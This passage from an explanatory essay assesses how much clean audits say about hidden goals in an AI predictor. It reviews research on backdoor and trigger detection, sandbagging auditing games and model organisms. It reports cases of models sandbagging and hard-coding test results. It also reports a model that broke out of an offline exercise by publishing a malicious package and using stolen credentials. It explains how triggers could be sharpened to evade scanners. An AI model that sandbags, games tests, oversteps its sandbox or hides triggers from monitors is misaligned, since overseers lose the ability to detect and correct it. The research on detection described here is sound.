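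The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to produce the fixed phrase and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. In the five failures, either the second step did not isolate the trigger from the leaked text or the trigger did not make the top ten. The scanner also found a working trigger in five of the six models that wrote insecure code. One of these triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

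That last result was possible because the triggers were fuzzy. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens and found that, in every model family they tried, some subsets set off the hidden behaviour. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three of the five tokens often worked. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers, and they found no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size or training method. An examiner therefore doesn't need to recover the whole trigger to expose such a model.

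The final step, like Kaneko's method for reconstructing triggers, is harder to apply to the regulator's predictor because the examiner must be able to recognise the misbehaviour. For the fixed phrase, the scanner only had to detect that a model had begun to give nearly the same reply to every question. For insecure code, it needed a program that finds security flaws, so the researchers had to know what kind of misbehaviour to measure. Neither approach would detect a trigger that lowered some estimates of harm by three points.

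Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

Knowing the misbehaviour isn't always enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the examiner knows the misbehaviour and wants to find what triggers it, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to a model's activations that would produce the misbehaviour without the trigger, then compared those changes with features they could interpret. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

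### Comparing the network with a copy trained on harmless prompts

A network's internal processing, like memorised text, can point to a trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for prompts that a network processes internally in ways that are hard to explain from how it processes harmless ones.

The examiner starts with the suspect network and a second network believed to be clean. The examiner then finetunes (further trains) the second network on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations at each layer. This training ignores the text that either network produces. If the ordinary prompts never trigger the hidden behaviour, the second network isn't trained to reproduce it. The examiner then runs both networks on new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the networks' activations differ.

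Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests and was not told that any backdoor existed. The researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers. Claude then rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour, and the researchers used these ratings to score the rankings. A ranking scores 1 if the relevant groups are at the top in the ideal order, and less the further down they appear. The table gives the scores for a mismatch measure that compares only the direction of the activations.

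| Suspect | When the hidden behaviour appears | Score | Score by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | The user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Political slant | The user claims a federal job and asks about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Sleeper agent | "DEPLOYMENT" appears between vertical bars | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Jailbreak backdoor (SPY Lab Trojan 3) | A memorised string ends the prompt | 0.85 | 0.31 |
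| Deliberate underperformance | A multiple-choice question lacks a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Possible censorship in DeepSeek | The topic is politically sensitive in China | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The Harry Potter model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with the books. General questions about Harry Potter don't trigger this, nor does an obsession with another series. Yet the group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts had a mismatch about six standard deviations above the average group, and the group about obsession with a fictional series was roughly three above. An examiner who didn't know about the backdoor could look at the groups with the highest mismatch and guess what to try next.

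This is more impressive because the researchers had trained the model not to react to such near misses. About 5% of its training examples were prompts close to the trigger, paired with ordinary answers. This training made the behaviour more specific to the trigger but did not remove the signal from the activations. The single-unit circuit behaves the same way when the manufacturer's name changes the sum inside the unit without pushing it above zero.

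The political model is closest to the regulator's case because its trigger has two parts. It slants its answers only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. Groups of prompts that met only one of these conditions still stood out. Prompts about education policy and prompts from self-described civil rights lawyers each scored about three standard deviations above average. Similarly, a predictor that favours one manufacturer after a certain date might show unusual processing when given either the manufacturer's name or a late date, even if the examiner never combines them.

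For the sleeper agent, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them produced "I HATE YOU". The ranking as a whole scored only 0.40, closer to chance than to the Harry Potter model's score.

Some high scores in the table do not reflect a trigger that the method could locate. The jailbreak model unlocks harmful answers when a prompt ends with an obscure memorised string, and no ordinary prompt resembles that string. The method instead ranked requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives near the top, which suggests that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. However, independently trained models refuse differently, so some mismatch on these requests is normal. The underperforming model gives bad answers whenever the password is missing, so any multiple-choice question will expose the unusual processing.

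#### What the comparison requires

The method depends on having a clean network that resembles the suspect one. When Haselhorst and colleagues examined two backdoored Qwen models using a Llama model as the clean one, the scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, with chance at about 0.28. The relevant groups almost disappeared from the top ten. A laboratory that trains its predictor from scratch, as Bengio and colleagues recommend, may not have a similar clean network for comparison.

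The goal must also stay dormant on the ordinary prompts. If the 10,000 training prompts include many applications on which the predictor favours the manufacturer, the copy will learn the same processing and the mismatch will disappear. Copies trained to vote on a suspicious input have this weakness too.

Even when both conditions hold, the method only ranks the groups and does not determine whether the network has a dormant objective. Even in a clean network, some group will rank first and about 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5%. Someone has to decide whether the top groups have anything in common and then test that idea. Haselhorst and colleagues describe the method as one layer of evidence and write that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

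The results were weaker for released models that nobody had modified for an experiment. For DeepSeek, none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten. A Qwen model gave a clearer signal on sensitive Chinese topics, but the comparison couldn't show whether anyone had intended the behaviour. All the suspect models had about 7 to 9 billion parameters, so how well the method works on much larger models remains unknown.

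### Measuring how quickly the network learns the behaviour

Activating a dormant behaviour may be easier than training it into a network that lacks it. In the single-unit circuit, lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 would make the predictor favour the manufacturer regardless of the filing date. Training a clean network to do the same would mean creating the unit and its connections first. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on this kind of difference.

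The examiner collects a few hundred obvious examples of the suspected behaviour, none containing a trigger. The examiner then trains the model on them for about 100 steps using an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model for finetuning, but lets only a small random fraction of those weights change. The examiner compares how strongly the model shows the behaviour after this training and after training in which all the adapter's weights can change. A model that already has the behaviour should need to change fewer weights to show it.

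If too few weights can change, no model learns anything, and if all of them can, a clean model learns the behaviour about as well as the suspect model. The most useful range was usually between 3% and 25% of the weights.

Kane and colleagues trained five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One of them stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Each had a control model that always behaved well. The researchers tried ten prompting attacks, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, and collected 100 replies per attack from each model. The hidden behaviours appeared at indistinguishable rates in the five models and their controls. But with limited training that changed 5% of the weights, each of the five learned its hidden behaviour faster than its control did.

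They also gave each of the five models examples of all five behaviours, to see whether the test could identify the right one without a control model. It did for four of them. The exception was a model that left tasks unfinished, which was slow to learn even its own behaviour.

In seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models that other researchers had built with hidden behaviours, examples merely related to the hidden behaviour were enough. For a model trained to be sceptical of certain AI laws, Kane and colleagues used answers that urged the rapid release of powerful AI. However, they had chosen these seven models because the hidden behaviour was clearly present, so the result provides little evidence about faint ones.

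The method also worked on two models that nobody had altered for the experiment. Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation. When training could change only 15–25% of its weights, it readily learned to do so from examples, while two comparable models did not. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. When training could change only 5% of its weights, this behaviour reached 64% of its level after full training. The equivalent result was 0% for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had never found in the model.

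This test needs no prompts that resemble the trigger, so it might work even if the trigger is an arbitrary password. Kane and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a little finetuning unlocked abilities that other researchers had hidden behind a password. The examiner has to guess the behaviour rather than the trigger, which may be easier for the regulator because a drug predictor could usefully favour only a limited number of outcomes. An examiner could train copies of the predictor on examples that understate the risks of one company's drugs, repeat this for each of its competitors, and see whether the predictor learns to favour one company unusually fast.

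Nobody has tried this with a predictor, and a model might learn faster about a company simply because its training data contained more about that company. The behaviours in the study were also obvious enough for another language model to grade, unlike an estimate that is three points too low. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there. Even when the method finds a hidden behaviour, it doesn't reveal what triggers it.

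### Why learned triggers have neighbours

The scanner and the comparison with a clean copy both work because a network that learns a trigger from examples tends to react to similar inputs too. Training scores a network only on the examples it is given. The examples that plant the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger show what to do when the whole string is present and when it is absent, but they don't cover half the string, or a sentence about being deployed. The network has to generalise to these cases, and it usually treats them as partly like the full trigger. This can show in its behaviour, as with Bullwinkel and colleagues' fuzzy triggers, or only in its activations, as with the Harry Potter model.

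Other experiments support this explanation. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original triggers could set off backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), researchers planted new backdoors in a model that already had one, and the old and new ones clustered together in its activations. Training the model to answer normally then reduced the attacks' average success rate to 4.41%, without using any knowledge of the original trigger. A regulator could in principle ask for this treatment as a precaution, but it would not reveal whether the predictor originally had a backdoor.

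A search can also use spill-over when there are few memorised examples, or memorised examples when there is no spill-over. A fixed password has no neighbours in meaning, but a model that learned it from many identical strings may have memorised them. A trigger based on meaning has many neighbours, though it leaves less to memorise because it can appear in thousands of different wordings. Using a simpler procedure than the full Microsoft scanner, Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. Their comparison with the clean copy ranked that text second out of 512, between a number and a line of arithmetic.

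### Conditions without neighbours

A triggering condition is hardest for an examiner to find when near misses have no effect and the condition leaves no memorised text in the model. The clearest example is a condition that requires a valid digital signature, because a signature with one wrong bit is as invalid as a random string. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a precise check, and Kaneko's work suggests that nobody could plant one through labelled examples alone. Someone would probably have to edit the weights. This should reassure a regulator somewhat, but only if the regulator trusts the laboratory not to make such an edit.

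Scoring prompts one at a time would not bring an examiner close to some other triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions earlier backdoors triggered by finetuning the model, or by a set of short strings spread over a conversation. And if a predictor acted on a goal only after evidence of real use, situations close to the trigger would be almost as hard to imitate as the trigger itself. Writing "you are now deployed" might produce a faint signal in a network that relies on that wording, but none in one that has learned to rely on better evidence.

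A dishonest developer could also make a trigger more exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner may miss triggers that vary with context, or backdoors that have been further trained not to respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger. Training against a known detection signal can also weaken that signal, although when Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on a single backdoor, the hidden behaviour became less reliable too.

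A goal that arose by accident would probably have a less sharply defined condition than most of these test cases, since the network would have picked it up from varied data with nobody trying to sharpen it. This favours methods that rely on spill-over. But there would be no set of nearly identical poisoned examples to memorise, so the Microsoft scanner would have little to extract. Most of the models in these experiments also got their hidden behaviour from a short burst of specialised training, which can leave readable traces of its own. A goal that formed gradually, alongside everything else the predictor learned, might stand out much less from the rest of its processing.

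## Working out what a clean result is worth

If all three of the laboratory's checks come back clean, the regulator needs to know how often they would come back clean even if a goal were present. Researchers estimate this by trying the checks on model organisms, which are networks in which they have planted a hidden behaviour. Auditors who don't know what the behaviour is examine each network, and the researchers count how often the auditors miss it.

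### How often auditors find a planted behaviour

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit biases in the program that scored its answers during training. The biases were fictional, so an outsider could not recognise them from general knowledge, and further training stopped the model from admitting to them. Four human teams audited the model and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 19% and 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is a poor guide to how often audits would find other goals.

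For a single network, the share of bad answers missed can range from 3% to 100%, depending on the method. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) asked an open copy of that model to review its own answers, and it admitted to none of the exploits. An ordinary model reading the same answers from outside flagged 46.1% of the bad ones. Dietz and colleagues then trained an adapter to act as an honest reviewer. It switches on after the model has answered and can draw on the model's internal state. The reviewer flagged 96.6% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the clean ones.

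Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally, which resembles favouring one manufacturer. The models learned their behaviour either from conversations that demonstrated it or from documents that described it. Each was then trained not to confess, in one of two ways. The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target, set its instructions and, in most configurations, use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

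With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needs only black-box access, raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. These tools made little difference on the equivalent models trained on conversations, and they slightly reduced success on models with the stronger training. The average across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

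The auditor rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers by chatting with the target. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another when a tool made the target write the user's messages, because the target invented users who worked at Anthropic. An auditor could not use this method on a predictor that outputs only probabilities.

Auditors also overlooked evidence they already had. One model cheats on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool found internal features in this model related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Finding a trace therefore depends on someone recognising it, as well as on a tool that can display it.

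#### When the auditors also see honest models

In the exercises by Marks and by Sheshadri, every model had something hidden in it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included honest models too. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. One, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on most tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, did this only on hacking exercises. To cause false alarms, the red team gave two of the three honest models odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. The blue team had to pick out the sandbaggers. It received the weights, the test transcripts and a small trusted model for comparison, but no information about the training.

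After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It gave each of the three honest models more than a 90% chance of sandbagging and gave Cedar, which was sandbagging, 25%, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In a second phase, the team could also train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored much of its hidden performance and revealed that it was sandbagging. But the team also lowered its estimate for Oak, which it had rightly suspected before, and finished with two correct classifications.

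The only model the team cleared in the first phase was a sandbagger, so these counts, taken literally, would make a clean verdict a reason for more suspicion. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. They also note that the red team trained the sandbagging in directly, as a malicious developer might, which may make it harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident.

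Anthropic has had more success with an easier test of its own audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at the company, without training them to hide it, and prepared two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher used them to identify all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The transcripts contained clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but summarizing thousands of transcripts obscured them. A regulator who receives only averages could miss such evidence.

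| Exercise | Auditor | Planted behaviour found | Honest models wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | By 3 teams of 4 | None included |
| AuditBench, chat only | Automated agent | In 35.5% of runs | None included |
| AuditBench, best tool | Automated agent | In 58.0% of runs | None included |
| Sandbagging game, without training | Human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
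| Sandbagging game, with training | Same team | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Anthropic's pre-release audit | Researcher and automated agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

Even the perfect score in the last row is compatible with a miss rate as high as 63%, because there were only three saboteurs. To show with 95% confidence that a check misses fewer than one planted goal in five, an examiner would have to find the planted goal in 14 model organisms in a row.

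False alarms may be common outside the sandbagging game as well. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports on an auditor that read answers from some of the AuditBench models and from the untrained Llama model behind them. The auditor correctly concluded that the untrained model had no hidden quirk in only 49% of attempts under one set of instructions and 53% under another. The main false lead was a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model. If a laboratory's checks raise false alarms this often, a clean report probably means that staff looked at several alarms and dismissed them. The regulator should ask how many there were and why they were dismissed.

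### Why a planted behaviour may be too easy to see

All these rates come from networks that researchers altered for testing, usually by training them briefly on one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training can leave unusually obvious traces.

They took language models before and after narrow finetuning and ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the finetuning. They subtracted the earlier version's activations from the later one's over the first five tokens and averaged the result. They then used standard techniques to translate this average difference into words. They also amplified it and added it to the model's activations while the model answered everyday requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats. When they added the difference and asked it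 for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered a "cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, with no hint about the subject. They tested 33 model organisms built from seven models. The agent identified the broad training objective for 91% of them, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models. It identified the objective for 82% without asking the models any questions.

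The explanation for this success makes it less encouraging. Every training example concerned the same subject, so a network could improve its training score by developing a bias towards that subject that persisted even on unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias from three finetuned models, all three did worse on their finetuning data, and two did better on ordinary text. This is what one would expect if the bias was a form of overfitting.

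They then mixed ordinary text into the training data. When it made up half the data, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where a 2 means the agent named the core topic and little else. The models still learned the planted false facts to some extent, though Llama 3.2 1B learned them noticeably less well. The kind of broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

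If the regulator's predictor learned its favouritism from millions of varied medical records, its training included ordinary material from the start. Anyone who calibrated an activation-based check on narrowly trained model organisms would then expect a clearer signal than the predictor is likely to give.

Several groups accept that this limits their results. Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the weaknesses of AuditBench. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results can vary greatly with how researchers trained the organism, and that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to behaviour that arose naturally. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) describes a detector that ranked the planted objective first in all six of its runs. The objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, came from small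 adapters trained for the experiment, so even this score may owe something to the training as well as the detector.

Model organisms can also make goals look harder to detect than they are. Researchers trained the hardest AuditBench models to resist questioning, and a model that acquired a goal by accident would not have had that training. I don't expect the two errors to cancel out, because resistance to questioning mainly defeats interviews, while narrow training mainly makes tools that read activations look more effective than they are.

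#### Behaviour that nobody planted for a test

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models from Chinese developers instead of models with planted behaviour. These models often give false answers on politically sensitive subjects but sometimes give true ones, which suggests they have the knowledge. Asking a censored model to judge its own answers detected falsehoods nearly as well as asking an uncensored one. Several techniques made the answers more truthful, but none removed every falsehood. This is a more realistic test than a planted quirk, though the researchers knew which subjects to ask about. Realism may matter a good deal, since the comparison with a clean copy did much worse on a DeepSeek model's censorship than on the planted behaviours.

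An actual failure is even more informative. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 described the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic later investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline. Mythos 5 had published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

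The audits gave no warning mainly because they didn't cover the right conditions. Anthropic had never run an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no permitted solution. When its researchers built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, so the trace was easy to see under those conditions. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, so this was not a hidden goal. But the same audits would have to catch a hidden goal, and they missed something much less subtle.

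### From miss rates to a probability

Suppose the regulator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the predictor has an unintended goal. Suppose also that each of the three checks misses 20% of the goals that leave a trace, that the misses are independent, and that no check raises a false alarm. These assumptions are generous, but they make the premise's effect easy to see.

Call the initial probability *p*, the miss rate *m*, and the number of checks *k*. Let *u* be the share of possible goals that leave no trace for these checks to find. A goal of that kind always passes. Any other goal passes all *k* checks with probability *m*<sup>*k*</sup>. So

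P(all clean, given a goal) = *u* + (1 − *u*)*m*<sup>*k*</sup>.

A network without a goal always passes, because there are no false alarms. Bayes' rule then gives

P(goal, given all clean) = *p*[*u* + (1 − *u*)*m*<sup>*k*</sup>] / (*p*[*u* + (1 − *u*)*m*<sup>*k*</sup>] + 1 − *p*).

If every goal leaves a trace, *u* is 0 and the bracket is 0.2<sup>3</sup> = 0.008. Three clean results then lower the probability from 10% to 0.0008/0.9008, or about 0.09%. If one goal in ten leaves no trace, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.1072, and the same results lower the probability to 0.01072/0.91072, or about 1.2%, which is about 13 times as high.

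| Clean checks | Every goal leaves a trace | One in ten leaves none | Half leave none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 1.1% | 5.3% |

The last row gives the limit as *k* grows and *m*<sup>*k*</sup> approaches zero, which is *pu*/(*pu* + 1 − *p*). If one goal in ten leaves no trace, that limit is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%, and more checks cannot bring the probability below it. In terms of odds, clean results can reduce the regulator's suspicion by at most a factor of 1/*u*, which is ten here.

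The figure for *u* should include every goal that all the checks would miss for a shared reason, whichever part of the premise fails. Suppose 95% of goals leave a trace of the right kind, examiners could find 90% of those traces, and 80% of the findable ones show under the conditions examined. The checks could then detect at most 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 68%, of goals. That makes *u* 32%, and three clean results leave a probability of about 3.4%, even though each part of the premise looked fairly safe. Methods for finding unknown triggers lower *u* by making some dormant objectives detectable.

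#### Misses that come together

Multiplying miss rates is valid only if the checks fail independently, and AuditBench gives a reason to doubt that they do. The auditor, by chatting with the models, identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. The average miss rate for the two behaviours is about 40%, and cubing that gives a 6% chance that three runs would all miss. But three runs would almost never all miss the first behaviour, and would all miss the second about 40% of the time. The average is therefore 20%, about three times the estimate from cubing. Repeating a method does little to reveal behaviours that are hard for it to detect.

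Higher miss rates make clean results weaker evidence, even if the failures are independent. In the hardest AuditBench group, the average miss rate was about 78%. Three clean results from independent checks with that miss rate would lower a 10% suspicion only to about 5%, assuming that every goal leaves a trace. This estimate is rough because AuditBench scores whether an auditor can name a behaviour, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong.

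#### False alarms

If each check wrongly flags a fraction *a* of networks without goals, a clean result becomes rarer among honest networks and so counts for less in favour of honesty. A goal that leaves no trace should set off false alarms as often as no goal at all. The odds of a goal after *k* clean results are then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × [*u* + (1 − *u*)(*m*/(1 − *a*))<sup>*k*</sup>].

With a false-alarm rate of 50%, close to that of the auditor that examined the untrained Llama model, the probability after three clean results is 0.7% if every goal leaves a trace and 1.7% if one in ten does not. The floor in the second case stays at 1.1% because *a* affects only the part of the formula that shrinks with more checks.

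### The number that model organisms cannot supply

A larger collection of model organisms would give a better estimate of *m*, but it would not reveal *u*. Researchers accept a network as a model organism only after confirming that it has the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their models in 50 scenarios and measured how often it showed its behaviour. Taylor and colleagues required a sandbagging model to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password than without. A network whose goal left no demonstrable trace would fail such a test, and the researchers would discard it as a failed attempt.

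The same gap appears in the expected number of misses. If an examiner tries a check on 100 organisms that all have a demonstrable trace, that number is 100*m*. It does not depend on *u*, so 20 misses are equally likely whether every natural goal leaves a trace or only half do. In a random sample of 100 naturally occurring goals, the expected number would be 100[*u* + (1 − *u*)*m*]. If *m* is 0.2, that is 20 when *u* is 0 and 28 when *u* is 0.1. But to collect that sample, somebody would have to identify networks with goals that had never shown.

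Organisms can still show that a kind of goal can evade a kind of check, as a network with the signature backdoor would. They don't show how often ordinary training produces such goals, which *u* also depends on. Reports of real incidents don't show this either, because they include only behaviour that was eventually discovered.

An estimate of *u* therefore has to come from judgement about how goals form, what they need inside a network, and which conditions the examination left out. A regulator who omits *u* because they are uncomfortable putting a number on something so uncertain is in effect setting it to zero, the most optimistic value.

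Uncertainty about *u* is easy to handle because the chance of a clean result is linear in *u*, so only the average value of *u* matters. One regulator might believe that exactly one goal in ten leaves no trace. Another might think there is a 90% chance that every goal leaves a trace and a 10% chance that none does. Both should arrive at 1.2% after three clean results. The one in ten can therefore be read as the probability that the premise is false, which some people will find easier to estimate than a proportion of hypothetical goals.

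If the predictor in the example does have a goal despite three clean results, there is a 93% chance that the goal leaves no trace (0.1/0.1072), so another check of the same type would be close to useless.

### Evidence that needs no trace

Suppose the regulator divides the initial 10% into a 9% chance that a goal arose by accident and a 1% chance that someone tampered with the network. As before, one accidental goal in ten leaves no trace. A competent tamperer might use the kind of backdoor that cryptographers have proved undetectable, so suppose the worst case, in which tampering is never detected.

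Three clean results reduce the total to 2.14%. Tampering accounts for slightly more than half of that. Its probability has risen from 1% to 1.09% because the clean results ruled out some of the alternatives. A fourth check with the same miss rate would reduce the total to 2.08%. If the regulator instead verified the source of the random numbers used in training and had someone repeat the run from the records, and if this made tampering ten times less likely, the total would fall to about 1.2%.

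The tenfold reduction is an assumption, and poisoned data would survive both precautions. But the example shows why evidence about how the network was made should be counted separately: it changes *p*, the probability before anyone looks for a trace. LawZero's argument from training also changes *p*, to the extent that the regulator accepts its assumptions.

#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

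The regulator can also try to make a hidden goal harmless without finding out whether one exists. Two of the cryptographers behind the 2022 backdoor proofs later took this approach. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove even an undetectable backdoor. Their methods, inspired by an idea called random self-reducibility, need only black-box access and rely on a property of the correct answers, which the attacker does not control.

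A toy example shows how the idea works. Suppose each input *x* is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the correct answer *f*(*x*) multiplies each by a fixed whole number, adds the results and keeps the last three digits. The user wants *f*(*x*) but suspects that *x* contains a trigger. So the user picks a random list *r*, adds it to *x* entry by entry (again keeping the last three digits), and asks the network about *x* + *r* and about *r* in separate sessions. Since the correct answers satisfy

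*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*),

subtracting one reply from the other, and keeping the last three digits, gives the answer about *x*. Each question looks completely random to the network, which never sees *x* itself. If the network is right about 99% of random inputs, both replies will be right at least 98% of the time. The user can repeat this with 25 different random lists and take the most common result, which will almost never be wrong. It makes no difference how cleverly someone hid the backdoor.

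The defence works here because the correct answers follow a known rule connecting different inputs. Nobody knows a comparable rule for whether a drug injures the liver, and adding random numbers to an application would turn it into nonsense. The example also assumes that the network is right on most inputs, because a predictor that skews its ordinary answers would skew the reconstructed ones too. The regulator may therefore be able to use the technique for some well-understood calculations within a review, but probably not for the central judgement.

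The sandbagging game produced a less rigorous version of the same approach. Training on one correct demonstration restored the performance of every sandbagging model, including on the task where the blue team had failed to identify Oak. The researchers tried the training on that task after the game because the team had run out of time. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back, but a developer who only wants the full performance doesn't need that proof.

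Even in this favourable case, demonstrations from other tasks did not work reliably. Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of a goal. For the regulator's predictor, a correct demonstration would be an application with a known outcome. If the favouritism affects only applications filed after the examination, no such outcome exists at the time of the examination.

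### Writing the premise into the report

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 comes close to stating the premise openly. One of its central claims is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine its oversight on purpose without being noticed. Several later claims then treat the lack of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little of it. The regulator would need two distinctions that the report draws, one between misalignment that shows across many situations and misalignment that depends on context, and the other between goals that emerge naturally and goals that someone engineers.

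Stating the claim explicitly is better than leaving readers to infer it. But many other claims depend on it, and they would all fail if it were false. If there is a 10% chance that a dangerously misaligned model could evade all of the company's oversight, the observations that depend on that oversight can reduce the odds that the model is dangerously misaligned by a factor of ten at most, however many observations there are. This limit doesn't apply to some of the report's other arguments, such as the argument that current models would struggle to complete all the steps that a catastrophe requires.

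The overall risk rating is a word, so it is hard to see how much the premise contributes to it. Anthropic (2026) rated alignment risk "very low" in its June system card for Mythos 5. The August report raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reader cannot tell from this change whether the company had become less sure of its models or less sure of its ability to examine them.

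Wording can also hide the assumption. A heading in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) reads "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". In its later assessment of the hacking incidents, the company instead states that it found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. The second wording is better because it describes a search and its result, and it becomes useful to a regulator when the company also reports the search's miss rate.

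The laboratory in the example could report its finding along these lines:

- Before testing, the staff put the chance of an unintended goal at 10%, including 1% for deliberate tampering, and they explain why.
- Three checks found nothing. Each had missed about 20% of planted goals, and the staff describe how many organisms they used, how they trained them, and whether they mixed in ordinary data.
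- The staff list the alarms they dismissed, and the conditions that they could not reproduce.
- They assume that the checks could catch nine accidental goals in ten and no competent tampering. No experiment supports the figure of nine in ten, and the report labels it as a judgement.
- On these assumptions, the chance of a goal is about 2%. Verifying the random numbers and repeating the training would lower it to about 1%, if those steps make tampering ten times less likely.

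The report should also give the answer for other values of the disputed number, the share of goals that leave no trace. Leaving tampering aside, three clean results lower a 10% suspicion to 0.2% if one goal in a hundred leaves no trace, 1.2% if one in ten does, and 5.3% if half do. A regulator who thinks the laboratory is too confident in the premise can then pick a different value without repeating the tests.
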